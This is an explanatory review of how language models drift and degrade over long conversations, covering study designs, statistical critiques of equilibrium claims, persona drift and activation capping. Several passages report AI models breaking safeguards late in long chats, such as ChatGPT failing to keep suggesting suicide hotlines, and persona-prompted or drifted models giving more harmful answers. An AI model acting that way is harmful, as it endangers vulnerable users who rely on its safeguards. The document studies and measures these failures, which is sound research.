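| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3 (10,762) | 57.6 (3,711) | 72.5 (4,476) |

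Every model reasoned less, by up to 74%, when something came before the problem. Accuracy usually fell by only a few points, though gpt-oss-120b lost more than 20 points after the Shakespeare. The models reached a first answer slightly sooner and then checked it much less.

Rodionov and colleagues confirmed this by cutting the last 64 tokens from Qwen3-32B's reasoning and letting the model continue with different amounts of padding. It stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without padding and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of padding. The reasoning so far was identical, so the padding must have caused the increase.

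Effects of this size can't account for most of the loss in sharded conversations, which are usually short. Li and colleagues limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, so five turns would total little more than 5,000. But a few hundred tokens of unrelated text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on a set of maths problems. A model that checks its work less may be less likely to notice an earlier mistake, so length can make the other two problems worse.

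### Running the comparison

All three explanations can apply to the same conversation. A model may guess what the user means, give an answer based on that guess, treat the answer as settled, and check it less carefully as the conversation gets longer. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the failure.

| Change | The model's own replies | A misunderstood request | Length |
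|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the replies with "Acknowledged." | Recovers | Still fails | Recovers |
| Replace the replies with neutral text of the same length | Recovers | Still fails | Still fails |
| Keep the replies and restate the whole request at the end | Still fails | Recovers | Still fails |
| Start a new chat with neutral text, then the whole request | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The first step is to remove the replies and try both kinds of replacement, because the short one also shortens the prompt. This works only if the user's messages make sense without the replies. If the user wrote "the second one is not working", the tester has to keep the reply it refers to or choose another conversation.

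Next, the tester puts the replies back and adds a message that restates everything the user has said. When Laban and colleagues did this, two GPT models regained about half of the performance they had lost. A partial recovery suggests that the request had become unclear to the model and that the old replies or the length of the conversation also did harm.

The padding test comes last. The added text should be ordinary prose about as long as the conversation, without blank space, masking or anything that resembles an answer to the question.

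Finally, the tester compares each version with fresh runs of the unedited conversation, not with the single run that failed, because a conversation chosen for its failure will often succeed on a second try without any changes. Ten runs per version are too few for one conversation, since a success rate near 50% then has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 400 runs per version, which the tester can spread over many conversations.

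## Judge whether drift in a conversation settles at a fixed level

Over a long conversation, a chatbot may keep drifting from its original instructions, or it may drift a little and then stop. The difference matters to someone who uses a chatbot as a tutor for a whole term or runs an agent all day. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a level that reminders can lower. Their experiments show no runaway decline over eight turns. The evidence for a fixed level is much weaker, because independent noise around an average would give the same results.

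### Drift as distance from a second model

Dongre and colleagues measure drift by comparing two models at every turn. Let $q_t$ be the next-token distribution of the model being tested, and $p_t$ that of GPT-4.1, which receives the same conversation history and the user's original goal. The drift at turn $t$ is

$$D_t=D(q_t\,\|\,p_t).$$

They describe its course with the recurrence

$$D_{t+1}=D_t+g_t(D_t)+\eta_t-\delta_t,$$

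where $g_t$ is the systematic change, $\eta_t$ is bounded noise and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. If $g_t$ is negative when the divergence is high and positive when it is low, it acts as a restoring force, like a spring. To look for one, they fit a straight line to the changes between turns,

$$\Delta D_t=D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t.$$

The line predicts no change at $D=-a/b$, and this is their estimate of the equilibrium.

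In one task, a model rewrites a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. The user's new requests increasingly conflict with these rules, beginning with "Make it slightly more conversational." The other task tests the language model that plays the customer in τ-bench, a benchmark in which the customer has a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. In some runs, this model received a reminder of its goal at turns 4 and 7. OpenAI's o1 scored its messages from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted the goal and the customer's profile.

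| Simulated customer | Divergence | With reminders | Judge's score | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Reminders cut the divergence by 6 to 12% and raised every judge's score. The averages include the turns before the first reminder, so the effect just after a reminder was probably larger. The paper also mentions reductions of up to 30%, but these come from another table, where the divergences are more than ten times smaller, and the paper doesn't explain why.

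The judge's scores are the better evidence that reminders help, because the judge compares each message with the customer's goal rather than with another model. Without reminders, the scores stayed level or rose slightly over the conversation, which is evidence against the common assumption that every extra turn makes a model worse.

### What independent noise looks like

Suppose that nothing carries over from one turn to the next, and each $D_t$ is an independent draw with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The slope of the fitted line is then

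$$b=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(D_{t+1}-D_t,\;D_t)}{\operatorname{Var}(D_t)}=\frac{0-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}=-1,$$

with $a=\mu$ and an "equilibrium" of $-a/b=\mu$. High values tend to be followed by falls, but only because most other values are lower. Dice rolls would give the same line.

More generally, if a share $\varphi$ of each deviation carries over to the next turn, the slope is $b=\varphi-1$. A pull toward the fixed level that removes a tenth of the deviation at every turn gives $b=-0.1$, and a divergence that follows a random walk gives $b=0$. A slope of $-1$ means that no deviation carries over to the next turn, so there is nothing for such a pull to act on.

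Independent noise also gives an $R^2$ of 0.5, and two of Dongre and colleagues' three fits without reminders have an $R^2$ of 0.494. If the noise is Gaussian, the rank correlation between the divergence and its next change is about $-0.69$. Dongre and colleagues cite rank correlations below $-0.7$ as support for a restoring force, although two of their six are weaker than that.

The next table gives all six fits. The standard errors follow from the reported slopes and $R^2$ values, assuming seven data points per fit. That number matches the seven changes between eight turns. It is also consistent with the reported rank correlations, which are all multiples of 1/28, as they must be with seven untied points.

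| Model | Reminders | Slope $b$ | Standard error | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.957 | 0.43 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.250 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.049 | 0.47 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.007 | 0.73 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.432 | 0.40 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.444 | 1.01 | 17.6 |

Every slope is within 1.5 standard errors of $-1$, so the fits give no reason to prefer a restoring force to independent noise.

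The paper stresses that $b$ is negative in every fit, but in such short runs this is weak evidence that the divergence settles at a fixed level. The highest value in a run can only be followed by a lower one, and the lowest by a higher one, so even a divergence that changes at random will usually give a negative $b$ over seven changes.

A slow rise could also go unnoticed. If the divergence climbs by $c$ per turn on top of independent noise, the expected slope over these seven changes is about

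$$b\approx-\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+4c^2}.$$

If the divergence climbs by a tenth of the residuals' standard deviation per turn, $b$ is still $-0.96$. For Llama 3.1 70B, whose residuals have a standard deviation of about 4.3, that climb would be 0.43 per turn and would raise the divergence from about 15 to 58 over 100 turns.

The slope of $-2.444$ implies $\varphi=-1.444$, so each deviation from the equilibrium changes sign and grows by 44% at every turn. A divergence one point above the equilibrium would be 1.4 below it a turn later, then 2.1 above, and 13 below after seven turns. The formula $-a/b$ still gives an equilibrium of 17.6, but the fitted model would move away from it. Nothing suggests that real conversations oscillate like this. One unusual turn may have distorted the fitted slope, and the paper reports a shift in all the models at turn 8.

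### What reminders do to the level

The paper describes a consistent downward shift in the estimated equilibria, but the estimate for Llama 3.1 70B rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. With residuals of four to five points per turn, a rise of 0.9 is well within the noise. The fall from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model isn't much more reliable, because the 17.6 comes from the fit with the slope of $-2.444$.

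Dongre and colleagues also state a bound on the distance from the equilibrium $D^*$,

$$|D_t-D^*|\le\lambda^t|D_0-D^*|+\frac{\epsilon-\bar\delta}{1-\lambda},\qquad 0<\lambda<1,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest possible noise and $\bar\delta$ the average strength of the reminders. If the reminders are stronger than the noise, the right-hand side eventually becomes negative. With $\lambda=0.5$, $\epsilon=1$ and $\bar\delta=2$, it approaches $-2$, and no distance can be below that. The mistake is to subtract the reminders from a distance, when they actually move the point from which one should measure it. A constant push of $\bar\delta$ at every turn lowers the equilibrium to

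$$D^*-\frac{\bar\delta}{1-\lambda},$$

and the noise keeps the divergence within $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$ of the new level in the long run. So the idea that regular reminders lower the level survives. But the bound assumes a restoring force from the start, through the condition $\lambda<1$, so it can't be evidence for one. In the fitted lines $\lambda$ corresponds to $1+b$, and five of the six slopes put it below zero.

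The fitted slopes also suggest that a single reminder wears off quickly. With $b$ close to $-1$, almost none of its effect would carry over to the next turn, so only a reminder at every turn would keep the divergence low. In τ-bench, the divergence of some models rose again after a reminder.

### When the reference model drifts too

The measure can't detect drift that both models share. Suppose a user asks for formal replies and then chats informally for fifty turns, and both models' probability of giving a formal reply falls together from 95% to 40%. The divergence is zero throughout, although both models have largely abandoned the instruction. If GPT-4.1 had stayed at 95%, the final divergence over these two kinds of reply would have been 1.1 nats. GPT-4.1 receives the original goal, which should help it hold steady, but its prompt also contains every lapse in the conversation.

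It is also unclear how much of the divergence comes from the measurement itself. Comparing GPT-4.1 with an identical copy on the same prompt should give a divergence of zero. The paper's text reports a value below 0.05 for this comparison, but its fit for GPT-4.1 without reminders gives an equilibrium of 1.8.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models personas such as HAL 9000 and held dialogues of more than 100 rounds, asking the same test questions after dialogues of different lengths. When users brought ordinary tasks, answers to general instructions eventually got worse both with a persona and without one. A score based only on the difference between the two conditions would not have shown this shared decline.

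### Longer conversations with an outside standard

A fixed standard can be simple. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots instructions that a short program could check, such as "Always reply in French." Two copies of a chatbot talked to each other for eight rounds, each under its own instruction. At every round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and checked the answer, without changing the original conversation. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own instruction less as the rounds went on and began to follow its partner's.

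They suspected that the instruction was receiving a shrinking share of attention. If every token received equal attention, a 50-token instruction followed by rounds of 200 tokens would have a 3% share after eight rounds and 0.2% after a hundred, and its share would keep falling toward zero. Repeating the instruction in every round would hold its share at 20%. Real attention fell less smoothly, staying nearly constant within a reply and dropping between turns, and the experiment didn't show that this fall in attention caused the drift. But repeating the instruction worked well, especially in later rounds.

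Those models are now old, but newer ones drift too. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 50-turn conversations. When the user set one rule for the form or style of the replies at the start, average accuracy in following it fell by 26% from the first turn to the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12%. The automated judge recognised only 88% of replies that obeyed a rule, but a constant error rate lowers measured accuracy at every turn without creating a decline.

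When the user replaced the rule partway through, accuracy returned to its first-turn level and then fell faster than before. Length alone therefore can't explain the decline; the rule's age also matters. However, when a conversation outgrew the model's context window, Canaverde and colleagues kept only the most recent part, which could have removed an early rule altogether.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether drift settles at a fixed level and whether reminders reduce it. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models each played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, 14 of them spoken by the student. After every four turns, four models that hadn't seen the persona rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The last column gives the reduction in the rate of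 decline after turn 8, when the reminders began.

| Intervention | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona repeated, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Instruction written to correct the latest drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Without any intervention, the score dropped by about eight points between turns 4 and 8 and then by about 2.4 points every four turns. It was still falling at turn 28, although the slowdown is what one would expect if it were approaching a stable level. If it kept falling at the later rate, it would reach zero, the bottom of the scale, within another 13 turns and could fall no further.

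Reminders on a fixed schedule helped mainly soon after they were sent. Scores fell by about five points on average over intervals without a reminder and hardly changed over intervals with one, although the intervals without one include the steep initial drop. Sending reminders only when the score had drifted brought no clear overall advantage. The tailored instruction did much better, but the model that wrote it received the student's ratings on the same 18 symptoms that made up the final score, so part of its advantage may come from targeting those symptoms directly.

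Leins and colleagues don't regard their result as directly contradicting the equilibrium claim, because they compared symptoms with an early rating instead of measuring divergence from a reference model. A customer in τ-bench is also constantly reminded of the purchase, whereas nothing the friend said restated the persona. Their study also has no human comparison, and a real student might show fewer symptoms as the conversation goes on.

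### Levelling off can mean that nothing is left

In the dialogues studied by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models given a persona drifted towards the behaviour of the same models without one. If drift levels off at that baseline, it has settled, but only because the persona instruction has lost its effect. Losing the persona wasn't always harmful, since models with personas initially complied with more dangerous requests than models without them, and refused more such requests as the dialogue went on.

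*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) also found that each model's replies move towards a characteristic region in a numerical map of their meaning. When copies of one model debated each other for 20 turns, the replies of different models began close together on this map and ended in separate regions, one per model. Repeated runs ended in similar places. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's region, though some models moved much more than others. Where a conversation ends therefore depends on both participants. Ko and Geiping treated the last reply as the endpoint, so they didn't test whether the movement had stopped.

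The best support for a constant level comes from *AMEL* (2026), which measures how earlier verdicts bias later ones. A model judged an item either with no history or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments, 90% of which had gone the same way. The bias was no larger after 50 judgments than after 5, and the author considers this consistent with the equilibria that Dongre and colleagues describe. However, the 90% share was the same at every length, so a model that responds to that share, or only to the last few verdicts, would show a constant bias without any restoring force.

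### Drift away from the assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift in the internal activity of three open-weight models. They recorded each model's average activity in up to 275 roles, such as a bard or a ghost, and subtracted the mean across roles from the activity behind ordinary replies. The difference is a direction that Anthropic associates with helpful, professional human archetypes. The researchers then tracked each model's position along this direction through conversations of up to 15 turns.

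The models stayed within their normal range when another model, playing the user, asked for help with coding or writing. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they moved far away from the assistant end. Harmful answers were very rare near that end and more likely further away.

The user's latest message predicted the position of the next reply well ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77), but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on that message and less on the model's previous position. If so, the position will stay level when a user keeps asking similar questions and drift when the user's messages become more and more emotional, even if the previous position has no effect of its own. The effects of the latest message and the previous position are hard to separate completely, because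 users write each message in response to the conversation so far.

Lu and colleagues also developed activation capping, which raises any position below a threshold back up to it. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that misuse personas, without lowering scores on the ability tests. But the threshold needs checking in each setting. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set in English don't transfer to other languages.

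Developers have also seen safeguards weaken. In August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long exchanges. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures.

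OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A score above 95% can't rise by 50%, so the newer tests must have been harder or different. The figures show progress on each test, but we can't tell from them whether reliability levels off, because they aren't broken down by turn.

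### A test that could show settling

A convincing test needs hundreds of turns. If each turn removes a tenth of any deviation, the true slope is $-0.1$, and the standard error of its estimate over $T$ turns is roughly $\sqrt{0.19/T}$, or 0.06 for 50 turns and 0.03 for 200. Drift that never settles also tends to produce negative slope estimates, so the estimate should be about three standard errors below zero, which takes around 200 turns.

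Running more short conversations reduces noise, but it can't reveal a failure that starts later. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) reports that the speech model Moshi failed to respond in time in 12.7% of cases in the eighth minute of a conversation and in 70.2% in the ninth, an increase that a seven-minute test would have missed.

Drift should be measured against a standard that stays outside the conversation. A tester can use an instruction that a program can check, or put the same questions to a copy of the conversation at regular intervals and then discard the answers. The user's messages should be drawn in random order from a fixed pool, so that they don't become more demanding over time. A second conversation with the same messages but without the instruction shows the model's default behaviour. If behaviour in the first conversation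 levels off at this default, the instruction has stopped working.

The tester should first check whether there is a trend. *IHBench* (2026) did this for 26 configurations of voice models by fitting the odds of completing a task against the number of user messages. The slope was negative for 24 of them, and the average was $-0.030$ per message. At that rate, a success rate of 80% would fall to about 69% after 20 more messages. A straight line can't show whether the decline later stops, so the tester should also fit the last hundred turns separately.

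If the late turns show no trend, the tester can compare the slope $b$ with slopes from two kinds of artificial data. Shuffling the measured values removes any carry-over between turns, so the shuffled data give the slopes expected from independent noise. Simulated random walks of the same length give the slopes expected from drift with no fixed level. The measured slope supports gradual settling only if it is closer to zero than the shuffled slopes and further below zero than the random-walk slopes.

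A more direct test is to disturb the conversation. The tester makes two copies at turn 100, adds a few replies that break the instruction to one copy, and continues both with the same user messages. Over many such pairs, a restoring force would shrink the average gap between the copies a little at every turn. If the gap disappears at once, the inserted replies don't affect later ones, and if it stays or grows, there is no restoring force. Inserting a single reminder instead shows how many turns its benefit lasts, and therefore how often an application needs to repeat it.
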